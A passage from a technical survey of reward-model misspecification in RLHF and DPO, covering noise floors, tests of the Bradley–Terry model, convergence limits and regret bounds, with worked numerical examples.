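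Deciding whether a given network can fit a dataset exactly is NP-complete for networks with a single output, such as reward models. The problem is easy when hidden units outnumber data points, because an exact fit then always exists unless two identical inputs have different labels. The hard cases are therefore networks small enough that the data might rule out an exact fit. These are worst-case results about exact fits to numerical labels, and Bertschinger and colleagues stress that good heuristics may still exist. In practice, though, a high training loss could mean either that the class contains no good function or that the optimiser failed to find one.

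### Two labels for each comparison

A second label makes the noise floor measurable. If the first response wins with probability p, two independent labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice the noise floor of the Brier loss for that comparison. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the average floor, with no model of preferences at all. Suppose two annotators disagree on 42% of held-out comparisons. The noise floor is then 0.21, and a reward model with a loss of 0.23 has an excess of 0.02. Since

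expected Brier loss = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

this excess is the mean squared error in the predicted probabilities. Its square root is 0.14, so the model's probabilities are typically off by about 14 percentage points.

We can also estimate the excess directly by averaging the product (label 1 − q)(label 2 − q) over all comparisons. Because the labels are independent, the expected product is (p − q)². Each product has a standard deviation of about 0.23 in this example, so 10,000 comparisons give a 95% interval of roughly 0.0155 to 0.0245 for the excess. Detecting a typical error of one percentage point (an excess of 0.0001) would take about 20 million comparisons with two labels each.

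The two labels must come from annotators drawn separately from the population. Suppose every annotator is perfectly consistent but tastes differ between annotators. If the same person labels each comparison twice, the labels never disagree, so the estimated floor is zero and the whole loss of 0.23 looks like the model's error.

Two labels per item are enough to estimate the floor of the Brier loss without bias, because that floor is quadratic in p. The Bayes error is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p, and this smaller value is not a polynomial in p. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that averaging it over a sample gives an unbiased estimate if we know each p exactly, with a precision that does not depend on the input's dimension. If we replace p with the share of a few labels, the estimate is too low on average. For p = 0.7 the true value is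 0.30, but the average estimate is 0.21 with two labels and 0.288 with ten. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) finds that this bias can shrink much faster than earlier theory suggested as the number of labels per item grows, depending on how well separated the two classes are. The floor of the log loss is not a polynomial in p either, so two labels do not give an unbiased estimate of it.

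### What the excess consists of

The fitted model's excess of 0.02 combines several errors. The class may not contain r*, there may be too little data, the optimiser may have stopped before reaching the best fit, or preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. On the sampled comparisons, the excess is an upper limit on the combined error from the class and the Bradley–Terry model, because the best member of the class can't do worse than the fitted one.

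A learning curve helps isolate the estimation error. Suppose the excess is 0.020 after training on 50,000 comparisons, 0.016 after 100,000 and 0.014 after 200,000. These values fit the curve 0.012 + 400/n exactly, which suggests that 0.012 would remain with unlimited data. But the curve 0.008 + 2.68/√n passes through the first and last values and gives 0.0165 in the middle, so measurements would have to be accurate to about 0.0005 to rule it out. The estimate of the remaining excess therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate. Letting the network grow with the data does not remove this problem. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that approximation error, unlike estimation error, has no rate that holds for every data source.

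Comparing nested models gives firmer evidence against the smaller class. Two models scored on the same comparisons have the same noise floor, so it cancels when we subtract their losses, and one label per comparison is enough. If r* were linear in the features, a linear head with d weights fitted to n comparisons would have an expected excess log loss of about d/(2n), which is 0.02 for 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons. A fully trained model whose held-out log loss is clearly more than 0.02 below the linear head's would therefore refute the linear model of preferences. Optimisation error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the linear fit is a convex problem. This method cannot refute the largest class available, because there is no larger model to compare it with.

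A developer could look for Bradley–Terry error by comparing the reward model with a general preference model that takes both responses as input together. If the preference model predicts held-out labels better, preferences may not follow a scalar reward, or the responses may be easier to judge side by side.

### Testing Bradley–Terry on its own

Statisticians can test Bradley–Terry more directly by giving every response its own free score, so that no limit on the reward class can cause a poor fit. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, analyse such a test for n items with k comparisons of each pair. They measure the distance between the true preference probabilities and the closest ones that Bradley–Terry allows, roughly as a root mean square over pairs. When annotators compare every pair, the smallest distance that any test can reliably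 detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), and Makur and Singh's test achieves this rate. Ignoring the constant, that distance is about 0.03 for 100 responses with ten comparisons of each of the 4,950 pairs. The number of comparisons per pair need not grow with the number of items. In experiments, they set the threshold for rejection by permuting the data.

The 2025 paper by Makur and Singh extends the approach to other link functions, including the Gaussian one, so researchers can compare how well different links fit. A wrong link can be hard to detect. In the first section's example of Gaussian noise, the strongest preference among three responses is 97.7%, where Bradley–Terry would require 96.6%. Detecting this 1.1-point difference at two standard errors, using only those responses, takes about 1,300 labels for each of the three pairs. Tests on many responses can pool such small discrepancies.

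Singh and Davidov (2026) look for preference cycles in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. Their main analysis concerns comparisons with numerical outcomes, such as the margin of victory in a game. They fit a score to each item and add up the squared gaps between the observed average outcomes and the differences in scores. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and a few cycles, their test detected the cycles 82% of the time, compared with 8% for a classical test from 1940 that counts cyclic triples. The new test also rejected a simple ranking by scores at the 5% level in each of nine NBA basketball seasons. Singh and Davidov also give a version for Bradley–Terry, but they say that developing better tests for win-or-lose data is an open problem.

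All of these tests need compared pairs that form a closed loop. Without one, freely chosen scores can match the observed averages exactly, and Singh and Davidov's statistic is zero whatever people prefer. The usual preference dataset has only one comparison per prompt, so it contains no loops. Comparing four responses to a prompt in all six pairs provides three independent constraints. The labels must also be independent. If an annotator ranks the four responses, the six implied comparisons cannot contain a cycle, even if the population's preferences do.

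When each pair is compared only once, Singh and Davidov's test for numerical outcomes cannot distinguish cycles from noise without extra information. Knowing a large set of items that are free of cycles would be enough. The test can also miss cycles that involve only a tiny share of a large collection of items.

Preference data can pass a test of Bradley–Terry even if the reward class does not contain the true reward, because the free scores may follow a pattern that no network of the chosen size can reproduce. The free scores also give no information about new prompts. For a linear head, similar tests could use the linear equations between comparisons described in the second section.

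### Estimating the best linear fit from few comparisons

Estimating how well the best linear function would perform can take less data than finding that function. Kong and Valiant (2018) prove in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* that, for d-dimensional data, a number of samples proportional to √d can be enough to estimate the performance, while finding the function takes a number proportional to d.

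Suppose each label is coded as y = +1 or −1, the responses are shown in random order, and x is the difference between their feature vectors. Suppose also that the d components of x are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The best linear predictor of y then has weights β equal to the expected value of yx, and it explains a share ‖β‖² of the labels' variance. For two different comparisons i and j, the product y_i y_j (x_i · x_j) has expected value ‖β‖², so the average product over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of comparisons estimates this share. When labels are mostly noise, the estimate has a standard deviation of about √(2d)/n, which is 0.09 for 4,096 features and 1,000 comparisons.

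We can combine this estimate with the noise floor. With labels of ±1, a disagreement rate of 42% means that noise accounts for 0.84 of the variance, so no predictor can explain more than 0.16. If the best linear predictor explains 0.10, the remaining 0.06 is its approximation error. An estimation error of 0.09 is too large to measure quantities this small, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 9,000 comparisons. That is more than the number of features, but far fewer than the roughly 370,000 needed to fit weights that come within 0.01 of the best linear predictor. Developers could use the estimate to choose between layers or backbones before they pay for a full dataset.

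Kong and Valiant's theorem for this case allows any relationship between labels and features, but it requires uncorrelated features or a known covariance. A developer can estimate the covariance from unlabelled responses, which a language model can easily generate. If the covariance is unknown, the error of the best linear model can still be estimated from fewer than d samples under further conditions, but not without any limit on the covariance or the weights. This explains why Müller and colleagues, who make no such assumptions, find that data cannot refute a linear class when features greatly outnumber data points.

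The method also applies to linear predictions of the probability itself, whereas Bradley–Terry passes a linear reward through the logistic curve. The curve is almost straight for preferences between 27% and 73%, so the difference matters mainly for stronger preferences. Kong and Valiant have a version for logistic labels, but it assumes that a linear reward generated them, which is what a developer would want to test.

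### What can be checked for each class

The table assumes that new comparisons come from the same source as the data.

| Reward class | Can data refute realizability? | Can data estimate the approximation error? | Can data certify that it is zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free score for every response | Only by refuting Bradley–Terry, using independent labels on closed loops of comparisons | Yes, as the distance from Bradley–Terry on the compared pairs | No |
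| Linear head, many more comparisons than features | Yes | Yes, with two labels per comparison | No |
| Linear head, fewer comparisons than features | Only with further assumptions, such as a known feature covariance | Roughly, under the same assumptions | No |
| Small network head | Yes, if a larger model clearly beats its best fit, which may be hard to find | Within limits, using two labels for the upper limit and larger models for the lower one | No |
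| Fully trained transformer | Rarely, at the usual dataset sizes | Only an upper limit, with two labels per comparison | No |

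## What does training converge to when the true reward lies outside the class?

If the true reward r* lies outside the reward class, the fitted reward still converges to the best-in-class reward as comparisons accumulate. Which reward is best in class depends on the pairs that annotators compared. Two developers with the same model, the same annotators and unlimited data can therefore end up with opposite rankings if they compare different pairs.

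### The limit of maximum likelihood

The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the limit from the law of large numbers, by which each candidate's average log-likelihood tends to its expected value. That value equals a constant shared by all candidates minus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the candidate's. Maximum likelihood therefore tends to the candidate with the smallest divergence, if that candidate is unique and some regularity conditions hold. Statisticians call this limit the pseudo-true value. Halbert White gave the rigorous conditions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica 50(1), 1982).

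A reward model predicts labels but not which pairs annotators will see. Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, extends White's results to conditional models of this kind. For comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry, the limit r̄ is the member of R that minimises

Σ ρ(x, y, y′) · KL( σ(Δr*) ‖ σ(Δr) ),

where Δr = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) and ρ is the share of comparisons that pit y against y′ on prompt x. If r* is in the class, it makes every term zero, so the shares don't affect the answer as long as they are positive. If it is not, lowering one term can raise another, and the shares determine the balance.

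### An example with three responses

The toy case in the first section had answers of one, two and three paragraphs with true rewards 0, 1 and 0. Let the feature be the number of paragraphs after the first (0, 1 or 2), and let the model be r = θ · feature. When comparisons were spread evenly, the best weight θ was 0. Suppose instead that 80% of comparisons are between the one- and two-paragraph answers, and 20% are between the two- and three-paragraph answers.

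In both kinds of comparison, the model predicts that the longer answer wins with probability σ(θ). The true probability is σ(1) = 73.1% in the first kind and σ(−1) = 26.9% in the second. The best σ(θ) is the weighted average,

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639,

so θ tends to 0.57. With the shares reversed it tends to −0.57. The first model ranks the three-paragraph answer highest and the second ranks the one-paragraph answer highest, but annotators prefer two paragraphs to either.

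More data makes the estimate of θ more precise but doesn't correct it. Its standard error is about 2.1/√n, which is 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.002 after a million. The usual formula for this error can be wrong under misspecification, and the Stanford notes give a replacement called the sandwich estimator. In this example, the two formulas agree if each comparison's pair is drawn at random, so comparing them would not reveal the misspecification. As before, adding the squared feature solves the problem.

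The dependence on sampling matters more when the policy supplies the responses. Suppose the reference policy writes one paragraph 60% of the time, two 30% and three 10%, and annotators compare independent samples from it. Then θ tends to 0.31, and training with β = 0.1 produces a policy that writes three paragraphs 88% of the time. If the developer then collects comparisons of that policy's responses and fits the reward model only to those, θ tends to −0.72. Retraining from the reference policy with this reward model produces a policy that writes one paragraph more than 99.9% of the time. Each reward model is the best in its class for its own data, but neither policy often writes the two-paragraph answer that annotators like most.

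### Embedding loss and agreement cost

In this example r* exists and one more feature captures it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Jing Dong, Yaoliang Yu and Pascal Poupart, separates errors that better features can remove from errors that no scalar reward can avoid. Each annotator follows Bradley–Terry with their own rewards, and p(x, y, y′) is the share of choices that go to y over y′ when all annotators are pooled. The reward depends only on the features φ(x, y), so responses with identical features get the same reward. Let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart. Then the expected log loss above the noise floor is exactly

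E[ KL( p ‖ p_φ ) ] + E[ KL( p_φ ‖ σ(Δr) ) ].

The first term, the embedding loss, measures how much is lost by merging responses that annotators treat differently. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the scalar reward fits the preferences that remain after merging. The identity holds because σ(Δr) is the same for every pair in a merged group, so replacing p with its group average leaves the second term unchanged.

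In one example, three responses have features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Annotators prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time with probability 2/3. If the reward model uses only the first feature, it must give the first and third responses the same reward. It therefore predicts that annotators prefer the first to the third with probability 1/2, when the true probability is 1/3. If the model uses both features, it can distinguish all three responses, but no scalar reward fits a preference cycle.

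If the two responses are drawn independently and uniformly, a third of the pairs contain the same response twice. With one feature, all the group averages are 1/2, so a constant reward fits them perfectly, and the embedding loss is 0.038. With both features, the embedding loss is zero, but the best reward is still constant by symmetry, and the agreement cost is 0.038. Adding the second feature therefore moves the whole loss from the embedding term to the agreement term and leaves the total unchanged.

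### The lower bound

Dong, Yu and Poupart also prove that the excess loss is at least

2e + ½ ℓ² P, where ℓ = log( (1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

Here e is the mean squared difference between p and p_φ. P is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every preference, as seen through the features, is at least 1/2 + δ. Each cycle is weighted by the smallest value of p_φ(1 − p_φ) among its three pairs, so a cycle with a very lopsided preference counts less.

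The first part is Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on KL divergence. For the second, suppose the log-odds around a cycle sum to C. The reward differences sum to zero, so the three fitting errors must also sum to C, and their squares to at least C²/3. Each squared error then costs at least a fixed amount of log loss. This last step requires the model's predictions to be no more extreme than the preferences it is fitting, so the bound does not cover every reward. (The paper's version for direct preference optimization has 8e where the same inequality gives 2e.)

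In the three-response example with δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.037 for one feature, which is very close to the true loss, and 0.012 for both features, which is about a third of the true loss.

If each new set of features keeps all the distinctions of the previous one, e cannot increase. How fast it falls depends on how smoothly annotators' rewards vary between responses. If each annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most L times the distance between them, and the features merge only responses within a distance s of each other, then e is at most L²s²/4, so halving s cuts this bound to a quarter. Cycles, by contrast, tend to become more visible as the features improve, although P need not rise at every step.

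### What richer features can and cannot remove

The paper concludes from these opposite movements that a representation can be too rich. This is true of the agreement cost, but adding features cannot raise the best-in-class loss, because a head can ignore the new features and reproduce any earlier reward. A larger class may need more data, but this decomposition leaves out estimation error.

The same qualification applies to the experiments. Dong, Yu and Poupart used synthetic preferences with built-in cycles and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of dialogues). They embedded the real items with pretrained sentence encoders and varied the number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. On the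 synthetic data the features were nested by construction, so any rise in the total for the explicit reward model must come from incomplete fitting or from error in estimating the loss. For direct preference optimization, they held the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so the total could rise.

The agreement cost is irreducible only if the head is unrestricted. In the paragraph example, the single feature distinguishes all three answers, so the embedding loss is zero and the linear head's entire misfit counts as agreement cost. Yet there is no cycle, and the squared feature removes the misfit. A real backbone also rarely gives two different responses exactly the same feature vector, so the decomposition, taken literally, would assign almost all of the error to the agreement cost.

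A more useful approach for neural reward models is to split the excess loss into two parts. The first is the excess loss of the best fit that gives every response its own free score. No scalar reward can do better, so this is a floor for every reward class. The rest comes from the particular model's features, head or training, and a richer class can in principle remove the part due to features and head. Lowering the floor requires a different model of preferences, such as one that takes both responses as input together.

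The floor can be positive even without a preference cycle. Suppose half the annotators assign rewards 0, 2 and 4 to three responses and the other half are indifferent. The pooled preference is 69% for the second over the first, 69% for the third over the second, and 74% for the third over the first. Given the two 69% figures, Bradley–Terry would require 83% for the third over the first. Every annotator is consistent and no two rank the responses in opposite orders, but averaging their probabilities produces preferences that no scalar reward fits exactly.

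Dong, Yu and Poupart then consider training that alternates between refitting the reward and shifting the responses towards higher scores. The embedding error rises whenever the pairs that the features handle worst also tend to have high scores, and nothing prevents this. The total excess loss rose in a ten-round simulation. They also prove that the process can stop only when all remaining responses have the same reward. Their update multiplies the current distribution by an exponential of the reward in every round, with no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so this result does not carry over to RLHF with a fixed π_ref.

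### A least-squares fit to the log-odds

When preferences are close to even, the best-in-class reward has a simple description. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives each response a free score and proves that the scores approximately minimise

Σ ρ_ij ( ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j) )²,

where ℓ_ij is the log-odds that annotators choose response i over j, and ρ_ij is the share of comparisons between them. This is a weighted least-squares projection of the log-odds onto the set of reward differences. It follows from the fact that σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4 for small t, which makes the conditions for maximum likelihood linear.

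The same expansion works for a restricted class. In the paragraph example, the log-odds in favour of the longer answer are 1 in the first kind of comparison and −1 in the second, so the projection gives θ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is near the exact value of 0.57, although a 73% preference is not especially close to 50%.

Xing models annotators who examine some pairs more carefully than others. The log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference multiplied by the attention that the pair receives. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 88% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time, because A's advantage over C is hard to notice. The majority prefers the higher-reward response in every pair. Yet when the three pairs are equally common in the data, both the projection and exact maximum likelihood rank B first. The projection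 scores A, B and C at 1.07, 1.33 and 0, and exact maximum likelihood scores them at 0.98, 1.11 and 0.

The strong preference for B over C raises B's score, and the weak preference for A over C keeps A's low. When the preference probabilities are close to one half, comparing A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs would restore the right order. A larger reward class would not help, since every response already has its own score. More labels would not help either, because annotators can produce the same probabilities by overlooking a large difference or by examining a small one closely.

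The projection also gives the extra log loss from using a scalar reward. The cyclic part of the log-odds is the part that no reward differences can match. Near even odds, the extra log loss is about one eighth of the cyclic part's mean square. For the cycle of 2/3 preferences, this formula gives 0.060 for each comparison between different responses, while the exact value is 0.057.

Xing measured this loss on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and pairs with few votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the mean squared log-odds, more than sampling noise would usually produce (2.5% on average). The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the formula's prediction of 0.0038. A rough correction for noise reduces the loss to about 0.0013 bits. The linear model in the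 paragraph example loses far more, about 0.10 bits.

This suggests that the floor is low for rankings of whole models, but it is weaker evidence about reward models because the votes combine many prompts. Averaging over prompts can hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt or create cycles that no single prompt has.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a similar projection but gives every pair equal weight, whatever its share of the data. The target therefore doesn't depend on which pairs annotators saw, although it is still a compromise when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold. The method needs an estimate of the log-odds for every pair, which is feasible for a few dozen language models but not for the possible answers to a prompt.

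### Limited reward classes and limited policy classes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons. It treats β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the reward of a response and fits this implicit reward by the usual Bradley–Terry likelihood, so limiting the policy class also limits the rewards DPO can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO converges to the implicit reward with the smallest KL divergence from r*, weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. The same formula gives the limit for a separate reward model.

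RLHF can be limited by its reward model or its policy. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data, exact optimisation and Bradley–Terry preferences. They judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, and π* is the best policy by this measure. In online DPO, annotators compare new responses from the policy as it trains.

| Is r* in the reward class? | Is π* in the policy class? | Outcome |
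|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in its class; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes contain the same rewards up to a constant, though online DPO can then beat both; otherwise either can win |

In the second row, the two methods give different results even though both are limited to the same policies. RLHF first learns r* exactly and then selects the available policy that earns the most reward. DPO selects the available policy that best predicts the labels, which may earn little reward.

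An example from Gopalan and colleagues shows that DPO and RLHF can move a policy in opposite directions. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, starting from θ = 0. Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best. Suppose β = 1, 90% of comparisons are between the first and third responses, and 5% are between each of the other pairs. DPO then fits mainly the first response's advantage over the third and settles at θ = 0.60. The best response's probability falls from 33% to 16%, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.87. RLHF with the correct reward lowers θ to about −1.0, which raises the best response's probability to 66% and the average reward to 2.42. If comparisons are spread evenly across the pairs, DPO also moves θ in the right direction, to −0.43.

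Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a remedy that adds auxiliary variables to the implicit rewards during training. They restrict these variables to directions that, for small policy changes, do not affect which policy RLHF would choose. The fitted rewards can then come closer to r* without a larger policy. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

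The paragraph example illustrates the last row of the table. Here the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp( θ · feature / β ), so its implicit rewards are exactly the linear ones. With comparisons from the reference policy, RLHF and DPO both settle at θ = 0.31 and write the preferred two paragraphs only 11% of the time, down from 30% before training. Online DPO with small steps settles at θ ≈ 0.07, where fitting to comparisons from the current policy returns the same weight. It writes two paragraphs 38% of the time, almost the most this policy class allows. Refitting from scratch in each round, as in the earlier version of the example, overshoots this weight.

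Shi and colleagues tested the first three rows and part of the fourth on GPT-2-large, using the oracle and the mostly frozen reward model described earlier. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. When only the policy or only the reward model was limited, the results matched the theory. When both were limited, RLHF and online DPO performed differently, which the researchers attribute to an especially weak reward model. Freezing layers also makes a network harder to train, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of what the classes can represent.

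Shi and colleagues argue that a limited policy class is the more common problem, because a good policy can be more complicated than its corresponding reward. A policy generates one token at a time, so the probability of the first token has to reflect how good the rest of the answer is likely to be. In their example of two-token answers, the reward is linear in known features, but the best policy's score for the first token also includes the logarithm of an average over all possible second tokens. That term may not be linear in the first token's features. If it isn't, r* is in the reward class but π* is outside the policy class.

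Even when π* is in the policy class, the extra term can make it harder to learn. If the first token's reward depends on only k of d features, a reward model can take advantage of that sparsity, but the policy's score may depend on all d features. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's estimation error from n comparisons is then at least of order d/n, while a practical method for fitting the reward achieves √(k log d / n). Ignoring constants, the reward-fitting error is smaller only when n is below d²/(k log d), which is about 200,000 comparisons for d = 4,096 and k = 10. Searching over all sets of k features would keep the advantage at any n, with an error of order k log d / n, but this usually requires too much computation.

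## Does a small reward error guarantee a good policy?

A reward class that excludes the true reward r* may still contain a reward close to it. How much the gap between them harms the policy depends on whether the gap is small everywhere or only on average, and on whether training finds the close reward.

### When an accurate reward is already in hand

Suppose a reward r̂ is within ε of r* on every possible response. A greedy policy gives the response ŷ that r̂ scores highest, while the truly best response is y*. Then

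r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − ε ≥ r̂(y*) − ε ≥ r*(y*) − 2ε,

so the policy loses at most 2ε. It can lose that much. If two responses have true rewards of 0.60 and 0.50 and r̂ scores both at 0.55, then ε = 0.05, and breaking the tie the wrong way costs 0.10.

A KL penalty makes the loss even smaller. Hong and colleagues' analysis of online learning uses the fact that the regularised regret equals the KL divergence from the learned policy to the best one, divided by η, where η = 1/β. A short calculation bounds this regret by ηε²/2, which is 0.0125 for ε = 0.05 and η = 10.

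Both bounds require r̂ itself to be within ε of r*. Having some member of the class within ε of r* is a weaker condition, because the learner still has to find that member from data.

### Learning from a class that is almost right

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies this search when the reward is approximately linear. A learner knows the d features of each of k responses, and that some linear function of the features is within ε of the true reward for every response. It tries one response at a time and observes its exact reward, but it may still have to try almost every response to find one close to the best.

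This is because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors. Suppose each response has a different one of these vectors as its features, and the true reward is δ for one good response and 0 for the rest, so trying any of the others reveals only a zero. A linear function whose weight vector is δ times the good response's feature vector gives that response exactly δ and, because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, gives every other response almost 0. The earlier example of hard exploration, finding one good response among many, is therefore within ε of a linear problem.

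Lattimore and colleagues prove that, for some sets of features, finding a response within δ of the best takes at least ½ exp( (d − 1)ε² / (8δ²) ) tries on average. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, this gives:

| Required closeness to the best reward (δ) | Tries needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 |
| 0.3 | 750,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 × 10^13 |

If r* were exactly linear, 4,096 well-chosen tries would determine it completely.

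A learner that accepts a larger loss needs far fewer tries. Lattimore and colleagues choose about 4d log log d responses whose features cover all directions well, observe their rewards and fit a linear function by least squares. The prediction for any other response is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most √(2d). Each observed reward can deviate from the linear function by up to ε, so the deviations can shift the prediction by at most ε√(2d). The response with the highest prediction has a reward within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best.

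The loss from misspecification is therefore of order ε√d. For ε = 0.05 and d = 4,096, ε√d is 3.2, which exceeds the range of a reward between 0 and 1. With the constants included, the guarantee is informative only when ε is below about 0.0055. The lower bound is less extreme, but it still implies that an error of 0.05 can make a loss of 0.3 practically unavoidable.

The same loss applies in every round when rewards are noisy and the goal is low total regret over T rounds. Lattimore and colleagues' bound contains a term of order εT√d, up to a logarithmic factor, and they show that it is tight when there are about as many responses as rounds. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm with regret of order d√T + εT√d when the available responses change from round to round, and the algorithm does not need to know ε in advance.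 The paper also defines ε less strictly, as the root mean square over rounds of the largest error among the available responses, so a class that fails badly on a few unusual prompts can still have a small ε.

### When the factor is smaller

The factor √d comes from extrapolating to responses the learner has not tried. If the learner chooses among only K candidate responses per prompt, the method of Foster and colleagues replaces √d with √K, and the reward class can be any for which online regression works, including a class of neural networks. For four candidates and ε = 0.05, the loss in reward is about 0.1 per round, leaving out constants. But this loss is measured against the best of the four candidates, and a much better response may exist outside those four.

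The prediction error also depends on the responses' features. Lattimore and colleagues measure how large a linear function can be on the remaining responses if it is at most 1 in absolute value on the q responses the learner has tried. With the best choice of q responses, this number determines the prediction error to within a factor of about two. It is 1 if every response has the same features as one already tried, and it can be much smaller than √d when the features of real responses cluster.

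A clear gap between the best response and every worse one also helps. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, assume that this gap is at least Δ. If ε is below about Δ/√d, then with high probability their algorithm's regret stays below a constant however long it runs. The algorithm fits its model only to responses about which it was uncertain, so small deviations from linearity cannot add up over a long run. If ε is above about Δ/√d, no algorithm learns efficiently in the worst case. For Δ = 0.5 and d = 4,096, Δ/√d is about 0.008, but the constants in the theorem lower the permitted error to about 0.00002.

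### A rare error that a policy finds

Training a reward model minimises its average loss on the training data, so a developer can at best expect a small average error. The model can still make large mistakes on rare responses.

Suppose one in 2,500 responses from the reference policy has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. All other responses have a true reward of 0.5, and the model scores them correctly. The mean squared error is only 0.0004. The model also orders 99.92% of random pairs correctly, counting ties as correct, because only 0.08% of pairs contain exactly one misscored response.

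If a developer samples 2,500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.18. The sample includes a bad response with probability 1 − (1 − 1/2,500)^2,500, or 63%, and whenever it does, a bad response gets the highest score. RLHF has the same problem when the penalty is weak. Raising η from 10 to 20 increases the trained policy's rate of bad responses from 5.6% to 90%.

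Coverage gives a general bound on the error under a new policy. Suppose r̂ has mean squared error m on the data source, and policy π gives each response at most C times as often as the source does. The mean squared error under π is then at most Cm, because each response's error counts at most C times as much. Choosing the best of 2,500 samples can raise a response's probability at most 2,500-fold, so here Cm is 1. The mean squared error under the new policy is 0.63, not far below the bound.

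To get from this to regret, we compare the best policy π* with the learned policy π̂, which maximises the fitted reward:

regret ≤ average of (r* − r̂) under π* + average of (r̂ − r*) under π̂ ≤ √(C* m) + √(Ĉ m).

C* and Ĉ are the coverage constants of the two policies. A KL penalty doesn't change the argument if both sides include it. Each average is at most the square root of the corresponding mean squared error. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels from the regret, so for comparisons we can first subtract each prompt's average error. After this subtraction, m is half the mean squared error in reward differences if the two responses in each comparison are independent samples from the data source.

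A pessimistic learner, which marks down responses that the data cover poorly, can remove the dependence on Ĉ. In the appendix to their comparison of pointwise and pairwise losses, Lee and colleagues obtain a bound for such a learner with leading terms √(C* m) + R_max √(C* log|R| / N). Here m is the smallest mean squared error in the class, N is the number of observed rewards and R_max is their largest possible size.

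### Why better algorithms cannot remove the coverage factor

Lee and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on these two terms by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their lower bound applies even to learners that know m and may output any policy, whether or not it comes from a reward in the class.

In their construction, each prompt has two responses, and the second is sampled with probability 1/C. On half of the prompts, by probability, every reward in the class scores both responses equally. The rare response is actually better on some of these prompts and worse on others, in no pattern that the learner knows. For C = 100 and m = 0.0003, the true rewards of the two responses differ by 0.245 on these prompts. There are so many such prompts that the data contain the rare response less than once per prompt on average, so the learner often has to guess. The proof gives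 an expected regret of at least 0.031 from misspecification alone, although the root-mean-square error is only 0.017.

The number of these prompts grows with N, so collecting more data within the theorem's setting does not help. With a fixed list of prompts, a learner could eventually ignore the reward class and record which response is better for each one. Developers can't do this for language models, which receive new prompts all the time. In the theorem, the learner observes rewards, but learning from comparisons instead would not obviously make it easier to judge a response that rarely appears.

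### Misspecification amplification

The lower bound assumes only a small average error. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that even with unlimited data, ordinary least squares still incurs the coverage factor when the class contains a reward that is accurate everywhere, not just on average. They call this effect misspecification amplification.

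Suppose the class contains two rewards. The first is off by 0.05 on every response. The second is right on 99% of responses and off by 0.499 on the other 1%. Their mean squared errors are 0.00250 and 0.00249, so least squares selects the second. A policy that gives only responses from the 1% has a coverage constant C of 100, and the second reward's squared error on those responses is about 0.25. The first reward has a squared error of 0.0025 under any policy. In general, the squared error of the reward that least squares selects can reach Cε², even when the class contains a reward whose squared error never exceeds ε².

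Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression to avoid this. The method compares every candidate reward f with every rival g, but only on responses where their scores differ by at least a threshold τ. It chooses the f that minimises

max over g of the average of 1{ |f − g| ≥ τ } · ( (f − label)² − (g − label)² ).

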